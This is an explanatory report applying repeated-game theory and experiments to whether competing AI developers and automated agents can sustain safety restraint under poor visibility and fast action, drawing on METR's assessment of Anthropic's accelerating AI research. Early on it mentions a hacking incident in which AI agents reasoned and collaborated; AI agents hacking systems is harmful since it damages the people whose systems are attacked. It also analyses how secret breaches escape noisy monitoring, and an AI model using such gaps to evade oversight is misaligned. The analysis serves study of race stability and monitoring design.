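# Can many competing AI actors stay stable when they see little of each other and act fast?

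## What would it mean for competing AI actors to be stable?

A handful of companies and at least two governments, the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Each bases its decisions partly on guesses about what the others will do. Researchers in game theory and international security ask whether such a competition can stay stable, which roughly means continuing without a runaway race or a conflict that no competitor wanted. Most of their concepts come from economics and the study of nuclear weapons, where strategists have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. Those concepts are harder to apply to AI because competitors see little of one another's most advanced work and that work moves quickly.

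An actor is any party whose choices the others must take into account. Some actors are developers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, kept research data out of a published assessment in November 2026 because the data might help other developers go faster. States are also actors, and they react to one another with armed forces as well as budgets. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces when two Soviet missile submarines approached its east coast. A growing number of actors are automated agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. A simple example is a pricing program that undercuts a rival program a second after the rival's price changes. A more serious example is the hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later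 investigated how the agents in that incident had reasoned and collaborated.

### What "stable" can mean

Nuclear strategists often use a two-part definition of stability, which *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) attributes to Edward Warner, an American representative at the New START arms talks. Crisis stability means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability means that nobody has an incentive to build up a nuclear force. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* treats this as the most common definition but argues for a broader one. AI needs a broader definition anyway, because software companies don't have nuclear weapons. For AI actors, crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first when conflict seems possible, for example by sabotaging a data centre. Race stability is the absence of pressure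 to build up, or to cut safety work, in response to rivals.

Stability depends on beliefs as much as facts. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, works from the economist Thomas Schelling's version, in which a crisis is stable only if neither side has *or perceives* a reason to go first out of fear that the other is about to. Acton also argues that crisis stability and arms race stability both reflect the worry that an adversary might strike first, but on different timescales. That seems right for missiles but fits AI developers less well, because a company can race for customers without fearing an attack, so it is safer to keep the two ideas separate.

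Economists and engineers add two more meanings. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no actor gains by changing only its own. A system is dynamically stable if it tends to return to rest after a disturbance. A system can easily have one of these properties without another.

Suppose two states each keep their missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. Neither can disarm the other by attacking first, so a crisis between them is about as stable as it can be. Now suppose each state bases its number of missiles on the other's. If each wants ten missiles plus half of the rival's total, both settle at 20. If one state then moves up to 24, the rival answers with 22, the first state drops to 21, and both totals return toward 20. Suppose instead that each wants one and a half times the rival's total, minus ten. Twenty is still an equilibrium, since neither state wants to move while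 the other stays there. But after the same increase to 24, the rival builds up to 26, the first state goes to 29, and the totals keep growing. Even in this endless arms race, neither state wants to strike first, because extra missiles don't help either one find the other's submarines.

An arms race can also stop while the two sides remain unstable in a crisis. Suppose a treaty fixes two states' forces at 20 missiles each, and both states keep their missiles at a few known bases. Neither is building more, but in a crisis, whichever state fires first destroys the other's missiles on the ground, and both states know this.

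### Why restraint is hard to keep

An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each actor does better by breaking a bargain whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both kept it. Take two developers who have agreed on a safety limit, with payoffs in arbitrary units:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
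| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaks it** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. B faces the same numbers, so both break the limit and end up with 1 each. This report calls keeping the limit "restraint" and breaking it a "breach".

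On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI world to slow the pace at which it improves its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), reports this appeal alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. An actor in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, because it wants everyone to slow down but is unwilling to go first. However, the behaviour doesn't prove that the payoffs match the table. A company might also act this way because it believes its own lead makes the world safer, and it would then be playing a different game.

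Restraint can last if the developers meet repeatedly, because each can threaten to answer a breach by never cooperating again. A breach then earns 5 today and 1 in every later round, while restraint earns 3 in every round. The better choice depends on the discount rate, which is how much less an actor values a payoff for each unit of time it must wait. Let *d* be the value today of one unit in the next round. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and a breach is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so restraint is at least as good when *d* is at least one half. A company that discounts by 10% a year and meets its rival yearly has a *d* of about 0.91, so it does better to keep to the limit. A chance that the game will end also lowers *d*. If the same company sees a 60% chance that the contest will be over before next year, its *d* falls to about 0.36, and it does better to break the limit now.

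That calculation assumes that everyone detects a breach immediately and with certainty. Under imperfect monitoring, actors see only noisy signals of what others did. If a rival's model suddenly improves, the rival may have secretly trained past the limit, or someone there may have had a good idea. Suppose innocent events look like a breach in one round out of ten, and every alarm ends cooperation. Then cooperation survives ten rounds only about 35% of the time, even if nobody cheats. A more forgiving rule avoids some of those needless collapses but leaves more real breaches unpunished.

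Transparency here means how accurately and how soon actors learn of each other's actions, capabilities and intentions. Timing matters as well as accuracy, because even a perfectly accurate report may be of little use if it arrives a year late.

### Three kinds of speed

People who worry that AI is "too fast" for stability may mean any of three speeds. Speed of action is how fast actors can change what they do, speed of information is how fast news of those actions reaches the others, and speed of capability growth is how fast the technology improves. Speed of action varies widely even within one field. In Acton's nuclear timescales, leaders may have minutes to a few days to decide on a preemptive strike, while an alert takes hours to days, moving weapons abroad takes months to years, and building up an arsenal takes years.

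The speeds at which AI actors act, get information about each other, and improve need not rise or fall together. Two trading programs can act within milliseconds on market data that arrive just as quickly, while neither program improves. A developer's models can improve every month while its rivals learn of the improvements twice a year.

Some disagreements look different once we distinguish between kinds of speed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, discusses rivalry over artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, murky period when states misjudge one another, and that a quicker and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the main danger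 is the pace, which rewards cutting corners on safety. The editors present this as a dilemma about speed. But much of Kreps's worry is about poor information, and on her account faster growth helps only if it brings clarity sooner, which it might not do if it happens in secret.

### What rivals could see in late 2026

Leading developers have stronger models than the ones they release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that including these internal models changes the apparent trend of progress as well as its latest point. Anthropic's internal models, according to Mowshowitz, don't fit the account that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old rate, though someone who saw only the public models could argue for it.

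Public tests help less than they used to. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. The tests are also becoming too easy for the strongest models. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on its tasks, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study from late November, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

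So the evidence is inside the companies, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. It drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

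Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing. METR, as a trusted outsider, saw a great deal, but Anthropic's competitors received its conclusion without much of the evidence behind it. They are the actors whose ability to see into Anthropic matters most for race stability.

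METR read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which makes it possible to compare what each disclosed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2," while the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

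Nobody lied about the number, but the factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in an early November securities filing that Cotra quotes.

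More disclosure doesn't remove all uncertainty, either. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but judged that the evidence in the report didn't establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on its own tests of the model. A rival without such access would have had to trust Anthropic's conclusion or guess.

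### How fast progress had become

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence for this estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

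The headline figure may be too high. Well-specified tasks are ones that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. The same index gives 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent climb, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR thinks it can rule out growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, as the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

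A doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger change inside the company. By Cotra's reasoning, capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Cotra acknowledges that every step is rough, but Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. A rival who saw only the finished models could easily miss a roughly tenfold speed-up in labour.

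News of these developments spread slowly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also dated November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 had been low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came sixteen weeks after July 15. At double the old rate, that is enough time for about as much progress as used to take thirty-two weeks.

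Between August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its regular forecasts of when AI will take over AI research sharply earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's forecasts had barely moved. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

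METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. The forecasters inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Their simpler extrapolations now give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

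Mowshowitz was unimpressed that people were surprised. People inside the laboratories had been saying much the same in public for some time, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. If that is right, some of the information was already public, but outsiders didn't believe it until METR vouched for it.

The forecasts may well be wrong, but they can still change behaviour because an actor discounts the future according to what it believes. A developer that expects the contest to be decided in 2027 is in nearly the same position as the company in the example above, which saw a 60% chance of no next round.

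## Does acting faster make restraint easier or harder to sustain?

In the two developers' game above, restraint is worthwhile when *d*, the value today of one unit in the next round, is at least one half. Because *d* falls as the wait for the next round grows, this condition also limits how slowly the developers can react. A company that discounts by 10% a year will keep to the safety limit as long as its rival notices a breach and answers it within about seven years. The company that saw a 60% chance of the contest ending within a year needs a faster response. If that risk is spread evenly through the year, its *d* falls to one half after about eight months. With the same payoffs and patience, this company therefore does better to keep to the safety limit if its rival can respond within eight months instead of a year, because it would benefit from a breach for less time.

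The folk theorem is the general result behind this arithmetic. Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium when players are patient enough, see everything the others do and expect the game to go on indefinitely. Under the same conditions, permanent mutual breach can also be an equilibrium, as can almost any pattern in between that leaves each player at least as well off as the punishment would. Faster reactions therefore make restraint possible for less patient players, but the theorem gives no reason to think they will choose it, so we need evidence about what people do.

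### An experiment with fast reactions

Most of the research comes from economists who study cartels, where "restraint" means keeping prices high. In the early 1990s, for example, airlines began using a computer system that let them change prices quickly and watch their rivals' prices. The US Department of Justice concluded that the system helped them keep fares up and cost consumers up to $2 billion. This kind of restraint is bad for everyone else, but the incentives work the same way as for a safety limit.

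*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) tested how speed affects restraint among students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Anonymous pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners. Each player earned 10 points if both showed restraint and 4 or 8 if both broke it. If only one broke it, that player earned 14 or 18 and the other earned nothing. In the continuous version, players could switch at any moment, saw each other's choices almost instantly, and earned points according to the time they spent in each combination of choices. A second version divided the minute into eight rounds, and players learned the other's choice only at the end of each round. In a third version, only one choice counted. The table shows the share of time the median pair spent in mutual restraint once players had some practice.

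| Breacher's payoff, payoff from mutual breach | Continuous | Eight rounds | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18, 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14, 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18, 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

The payoffs mattered a lot when the game had eight rounds but very little when it ran in continuous time. When one player broke restraint, the other typically responded in about 0.6 seconds, so the first player gained almost nothing. A player who tried to restart cooperation also lost almost nothing, because they could withdraw an unanswered offer within a second or so. When a player broke restraint with more than ten seconds left, the pair returned to it in 85% of cases.

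Most players held back until the last three seconds or later. This is a little at odds with theory, because they knew exactly when the game would end. A breach in the last instant can't be punished, so both players should break then. But if both will break then, neither has a reason to hold back just before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, back to the start.

Friedman and Oprea explain this with an idea from the economist Roy Radner. A player who keeps restraint until the other breaks it would have done best by breaking it just before the other did. With payoffs of 18 and 4, missing that moment loses the player 12 points times the reaction time, measured as a fraction of the minute. In continuous play the reaction time is about a hundredth of a minute, so the loss is 0.12 points out of a possible 10. With eight rounds it is an eighth of a minute, and the loss is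 1.5 points. In continuous play, a player who breaks restraint much too early loses far more than 0.12 points, because they then earn 4 points a minute instead of 10. So a player who doesn't mind losing about 1% of the possible earnings has no reason to hurry.

With some further assumptions about when players break restraint, this reasoning gives a formula for the expected level of restraint. For payoffs of 18 and 4, the formula gives 96% in continuous time and 47% with eight rounds. The experimental results were 89% and 50%. Friedman and Oprea then ran new sessions with between 2 and 60 rounds per minute. Restraint never took hold at two or four rounds per minute. At faster rates it rose almost in proportion as the delay between rounds shrank, and at 60 it was close to the continuous-time level. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other equilibria of the same kind would give other predictions,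 but the formula also fits the data collected afterwards, which is some evidence for it.

Two features of the experiment made speed especially helpful for sustaining restraint. Participants always knew whether a breach had happened, and someone who broke restraint for half a second gained only half a second's profit. A secret training run, by contrast, might give a developer a lasting lead.

### Punishing when nobody cheated

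The first of those features rarely holds outside the laboratory. Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a member secretly sells more than agreed and when demand is weak. The cartel can still hold together if its members start a price war whenever the price drops below a trigger level and return to restraint afterwards.

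In this equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. The members can infer that nobody cheated, because they know cheating was unprofitable, but they have to fight the price war anyway. If they excused every low price that had an innocent explanation, cheating would go unpunished and somebody would cheat. Under imperfect monitoring, restraint therefore brings recurring losses from punishments that nobody deserved.

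The cost depends on how well the signal separates guilt from innocence, and that can get worse as the players speed up.

### Patience, action periods and reporting lags

In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce distinguished three changes to a repeated game: lowering the interest rate, which makes players more patient; shortening the period for which players must stick to an action, which lets them act faster; and shortening the lag before they receive the accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, the three changes are equivalent because each gives future punishment more weight. With imperfect monitoring, more patience always helps cooperation, but when the interest rate is already low, the other two changes always make it harder.

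The developers' game shows why. To simplify the numbers, we subtract 1 from every payoff in the table and halve the result. Mutual restraint is then worth 1 per round, permanent punishment is worth 0, and a breach gains the breacher 1 extra. Suppose the developers use symmetric strategies, meaning both follow the same rule and any punishment hits both.

In each round there is some chance, *q*, of a bad signal even if both keep restraint. A breach makes the bad signal *L* times as likely. Let *x* be the expected future loss when a bad signal appears, which depends on how often the developers punish one. A breach gains 1 now and raises the expected loss from *qx* to *Lqx*. To deter it, (*L* − 1)*qx* must be at least 1, so *qx* must be at least 1/(*L* − 1). But *qx* is also what honest developers lose in every round to punishments they don't deserve. The best they can do is therefore

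value of restraint = 1 − 1/(*L* − 1).

If *L* is 2 or less, false alarms cancel the entire benefit of restraint. Patience doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters because *x* cannot be larger than the whole value of the future, so the developers have to care enough about the future for the threat to be big enough.

Now suppose the developers learn of breaches through alarms, such as a leak from an employee, and that some alarms are false. Alarms come at a rate of 0.5 a month after a breach and 0.1 a month otherwise. When the developers can change course very often, two alarms almost never fall in the same period, so they have to act on single alarms. A single alarm is five times as likely after a breach as without one, and the value of restraint is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Shortening the period further makes almost no difference, because the chance of an alarm shrinks in the same proportion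 with or without a breach.

As another check on this figure, suppose developers discount the future at 10% a month and punish one alarm in three, chosen at random. If they all keep to the limit, restraint lasts 30 months on average before a false alarm ends it. A developer that breaks the limit earns twice as much per month but is punished after six months on average. Keeping to the limit and breaking it are then both worth 0.75, so breaking it gains nothing.

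Longer periods help even with alarms, if the developers are patient. Over five months, honest developers would see three or more alarms only about 1.4% of the time, while a breacher would see them 46% of the time. Punishing only after three or more alarms gives an *L* of about 32 and a value of about 0.97.

The picture is quite different if the evidence comes as reassurance. Suppose a developer that keeps the limit produces some reassuring event, such as a clean inspection, at a rate of 0.5 a month, and one that breaks it does so at only 0.1 a month. The bad signal is now silence. Over a period of *t* months, silence has a probability of *e*^(−0.5*t*) under restraint and *e*^(−0.1*t*) after a breach, so *L* is *e*^(0.4*t*). For patient developers this gives:

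| Months between chances to change course | *L* | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| about 1.7 or less | 2.0 or less | none |

Five months of silence is suspicious, but a week of silence is normal for everyone. Developers who react weekly can therefore deter anyone only by treating normal silence as a sign of guilt, and then restraint isn't worth having. More patience doesn't help, because *L* stays the same.

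Periods can also be too long, because whoever breaches the limit then benefits for longer before anyone can respond. The company that sees a 60% chance of the contest ending within a year discounts the future by about 8% a month. When reassurance is the only evidence, symmetric punishment can just keep this company within the limit if periods last three months, but not if they last five.

Now suppose that developers can change course every month, instead of being held to one action for a whole period. If they also get news of reassuring events every month, *L* is about 1.5 and restraint fails. But if the news comes in batches covering five months, very patient developers can punish only when a batch is silent, meaning that it reports no reassuring event in any of the five months. That one threat deters a breach in each month, and the loss from false punishment is spread over all five. The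 value of restraint rises to about 0.59. This is lower than the 0.84 for developers who must stick to one action for five months, because a developer can now cheat for a single month, which raises the chance of a silent batch only from about 8% to 12%. In this example, slower action and slower information both help, but by different amounts.

These figures apply only to symmetric strategies. In the setting of Pearce and colleagues, strategies that treat the two players differently may achieve some cooperation even where symmetric ones achieve none, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz note in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*.

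### When information trickles in

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) prove that two firms selling the same product cannot sustain collusion under three conditions. First, noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events. Second, the firms can react to it quickly. Third, the public signal depends only on the firms' total output, so it does not reveal which firm broke the agreement. As the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the best profit the firms can sustain falls to what they would earn without an agreement.

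A rough calculation with the developers' payoffs shows how this happens. Suppose they watch a noisy indicator, and a breach lowers its monthly average by one standard deviation (the typical size of the noise). If they check monthly and punish readings at least two standard deviations below normal, they catch a breacher in about 16% of months and punish innocent developers in about 2.3%. The ratio of these rates, *L*, is about 7, and restraint is worth 0.83.

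If they instead check and react about every seven hours, a hundred times as often, a breach shifts the average by only a tenth of a standard deviation. To get *L* up to even 2, they would have to punish only readings nearly seven standard deviations below normal. Such readings come up a few times in a trillion checks, whether or not anyone cheats, so the threat of punishment wouldn't deter anyone. A looser trigger would punish the innocent almost as often as the guilty. Each breach gains less because it lasts only seven hours, but the evidence gets worse faster than the gain shrinks.

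Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why developers can't solve this by waiting to judge a month's readings together if they see each reading as it arrives. If the first half of the month looks good, punishment is unlikely and each developer can safely cheat in the second half. If it looks bad, each has a reason to behave better for a while. But each also expects the other to help pull the readings back up, and sharing the burden of avoiding punishment gives each more reason to cheat from the beginning. The five-month batches in the earlier example avoided this problem because nobody saw any of the news until the whole batch arrived.

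Fines don't help either, as long as the third condition holds. If the firms can't tell who broke the agreement, any payment that discourages one from overproducing encourages the other. For example, suppose they take turns, with one firm supplying the whole market while the other stays out. To stop the idle firm from cheating, the agreement could extend the active firm's turn whenever the price falls too low, but then the active firm would want to push the price down to prolong its turn.

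The theorem describes the limit as the time between decisions shrinks to zero, and it doesn't imply that slower is always better. Firms can come close to full collusion at any fixed time between decisions if they are patient enough. For a given level of patience, collusion works best at some intermediate speed, because when reactions are very slow, a firm that breaks the agreement profits for too long before the others respond.

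A real cartel seems to have run into this difficulty. Producers of the amino acid lysine first tried to collude by setting a target price and watching whether it held. When prices fell, European executives blamed the American company ADM. An ADM executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers", although ADM was overproducing. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output every month, and companies that sold more than their share had to buy lysine from those that sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this removed two of their conditions, since information now came monthly instead of through a continuously observed market price, and it identified the offender. One cartel can't prove the theory, and individual figures would have helped even if speed had not been a problem.

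### A laboratory test

*Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) tested whether people behave this way. At Tilburg University, pairs of students played two firms that each produced either 3 units, which was restraint, or 4. The average payoffs were those of the two developers minus 1. Both players earned 2 under mutual restraint and 0 under mutual breach, while a lone breacher earned 4 and left the other with −1. Players saw only a price, which included random noise with a standard deviation of 1.3. When one firm switched from 3 units to 4, the average price fell by only 1, so a single price was weak evidence of a breach.

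The experimenters let some players change their choice every period, others every two periods, and others every three. Each time a choice expired, the game could end, with the probability set so that the expected length was about the same for everyone, between 10 and 11.5 periods. Each student played seven games against different opponents. With these payoffs, collusion is theoretically possible only when the delay between choices is two periods. With a delay of one, the evidence is too noisy, and with a delay of three, breaking the collusion stays profitable for too long.

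The students didn't follow the theory. They chose restraint 27.7% of the time with a delay of one, 24.1% with a delay of two and 22.9% with a delay of three, and the differences were not statistically significant. Letting players chat before each game affected restraint much more than the delay did. With chat, restraint became much more common at every delay, and Bigoni and colleagues found significantly more of it at the middle delay than at the other two.

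*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012), an earlier paper on the first six sessions, suggests that experience may also matter. In the early games, players showed restraint most often with the shortest delay, as one would expect if they thought only about quick punishment. Over the seven games, restraint declined with delays of one and three but not two. By the last two games, restraint was most common with a delay of two, although the difference from a delay of one was not significant.

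I would not expect the experiment to show a large effect even if the theory were right. I worked through the formula in the 2012 paper, and at every delay the threat of punishment is within about 6% of the gain from a breach. A student who was slightly cautious, or felt slightly guilty about cheating, could easily make the opposite choice from the one the formula predicts. The results do show that quick reactions are much less effective at sustaining restraint when players can't see what the others did. Friedman and Oprea's students went from no restraint to about 90% as reactions got faster, while the Tilburg students who couldn't talk stayed near 25% throughout.

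### Which kind of evidence do AI actors have?

None of these papers is about AI, and applying them means deciding which signals AI evidence resembles.

Some evidence comes suddenly, like an alarm. An employee might reveal a secret training run, a security team might catch an intruder, or a company might release a model that it could hardly have built within the agreed limit. Such events are much more likely after a breach and usually point to one actor. Rivals can reasonably react to them quickly, although the example above suggests that they shouldn't punish every one.

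Inspections and voluntary disclosures are closer to reassurance. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a rival that wanted fresh proof of good behaviour every week would almost never get it. If rivals had only this kind of evidence, they would do better to agree on how often to expect it and not to react to its absence in between.

Benchmark scores, electricity use and hiring look more like the noisy price. Even about a year of benchmark scores gave only a rough estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, so one week's scores would be very weak evidence of whether a developer had just broken a limit. Each score can be traced to a particular developer, though, so benchmark scores don't meet the third condition for impossibility. Total demand for AI chips is worse in this respect because it doesn't identify which buyer broke an agreement, and with more actors there are more possible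 culprits.

Faster growth in capabilities can also weaken restraint, even if the evidence stays as good. If AI improves twice as fast, an actor may gain twice as much from a month of secret work past the limit. In the formula, doubling this gain also doubles the loss from false punishment, and the value of restraint falls from 0.75 to 0.5 with alarms and from 0.84 to 0.69 with five-month reassurance. If the gain from a breach quadruples, alarms can't sustain restraint at all.

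For automated agents, the effect of speed depends largely on what they can observe. Two pricing programs that read each other's posted prices are roughly like Friedman and Oprea's students, and faster reactions should help them keep prices high. If two security agents have to guess each other's intentions from network traffic, they are closer to Sannikov and Skrzypacz's firms, and faster reactions without better evidence could make a truce harder to keep.

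## How much harder does each extra actor make restraint?

Most of the results above concern two players. The philosopher David Hume thought that cooperation was harder in larger groups. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part. But he thought a thousand people couldn't reach such an agreement, because each would try to leave the work to the others.

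*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example of a large group that does cooperate. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 producers, who make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors each member's sales, and if a member breaks the rules, it can search their sugar shack, impound the syrup, impose fines and eventually seize the farm. Members obey because of these penalties, and don't seem to worry that one cheat will start a price war. The paper's theorems explain why a group this large needs both evidence about individual members and penalties aimed at them.

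### How much a group needs to know

If nobody ever makes a mistake, a large group needs very little information to maintain restraint. Suppose a monthly one-bit announcement reveals only whether all the developers kept to the safety limit. A single breach changes the answer to "no", so if everyone threatens to stop cooperating after a "no", the threat deters each of a thousand developers as well as it would deter each of two.

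Noise changes this. Suppose each developer has a one-in-ten chance of looking guilty in any month, even if it kept to the limit. With a thousand developers, about a hundred would look guilty every month, and the answer would always be "no". The announcement could instead reveal whether more than, say, 120 look guilty, but one developer's conduct would rarely change the answer.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a general limit on what any such scheme can achieve, for any number of players. In every equilibrium,

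gain from a breach ≤ √( *d*/(1 − *d*) × detectability × payoff variance ),

where *d* is again the value today of one unit in the next round, and 1 − *d* is the discount rate. Detectability measures how much a breach changes the odds of the various signals. Payoff variance measures how much an actor's payoffs go up and down during the game. It matters because others can't reward or punish an actor whose payoffs never change.

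Patience can therefore make up for poor evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a two-player game much like the developers', in which each player's conduct produces its own public signal. If the signals are right only 55% of the time, players can get at most 95% of the payoff from full restraint when they discount by 1% a round, and at most 57% when they discount by 8%. If the signals are right 90% of the time, the bound is above 99% at both discount rates.

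With many actors, detectability becomes scarce. The 2026 paper measures a monitoring system by its channel capacity, *C*, a concept from information theory. Channel capacity is the most that the system's signals could reveal in one round about what individual actors did. A signal with two possible values has a capacity of at most one bit, and a signal with four has at most two. If each actor's noise is independent of the others', what the signal reveals about each of them separately can't add up to more than *C*. With *N* actors, the average is at most *C*/*N*. Combining this with the earlier bound gives

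average gain from a breach ≤ constant × √( *d*/(1 − *d*) × *C*/*N* ).

The constant depends on the noise and the range of payoffs. When the right-hand side is close to zero, actors must behave almost as if they would never meet again, which in a prisoner's dilemma means breaking the limit. Cooperation is therefore impossible when capacity per actor is far below the discount rate. If the number of actors quadruples while monitoring stays the same, the largest temptation that an equilibrium can deter falls by half.

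Suppose the public learns one yes-or-no finding a month. Capacity is then at most one bit, or 1/*N* bits per actor. At a discount rate of 1% a month, restraint becomes hard to sustain when *N* is far above 100. A company that sees a 60% chance of the contest ending within a year discounts by about 8% a month, and among such companies the difficulty begins when *N* is far above 12. These numbers show how the difficulty scales and are not real thresholds. With 10% noise, the constant is so large that the theorem rules nothing out until there are roughly 10,000 actors at the lower discount rate, or roughly 1,000 at the higher one.

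The theorem also covers a "blind" game, in which a neutral mediator sees every signal and privately recommends an action to each player, and the mediator doesn't raise the limit. So a trusted inspectorate can't get around the limit by keeping its evidence confidential and giving good advice unless it also gathers more information.

### Auditing at random

Sugaya and Wolitzky find that random auditing is close to the best use of scarce inspections. In each round, the inspectors pick some actors at random and publish what those actors did. Nearly any outcome that everyone clearly prefers to mutual breach can then be an equilibrium, as long as (1 − *d*) × *N* × log *N* is small enough compared with *C*. This nearly matches the impossibility theorem, differing by a factor of log *N*, which is about 4.6 for 100 actors.

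The general version of this result requires separate, independent signals about each actor. Every breach must noticeably change the odds of signals that are not extremely rare, and the gain from a breach must stay bounded as the group grows. The factor of log *N* comes from how the proof rewards good behaviour. Each actor builds up a score over a long review period, and if anyone's score becomes extreme, incentives break down for everyone until the next period. Someone is more likely to reach an extreme score in a larger group, so the actors need to be patient enough for longer reviews.

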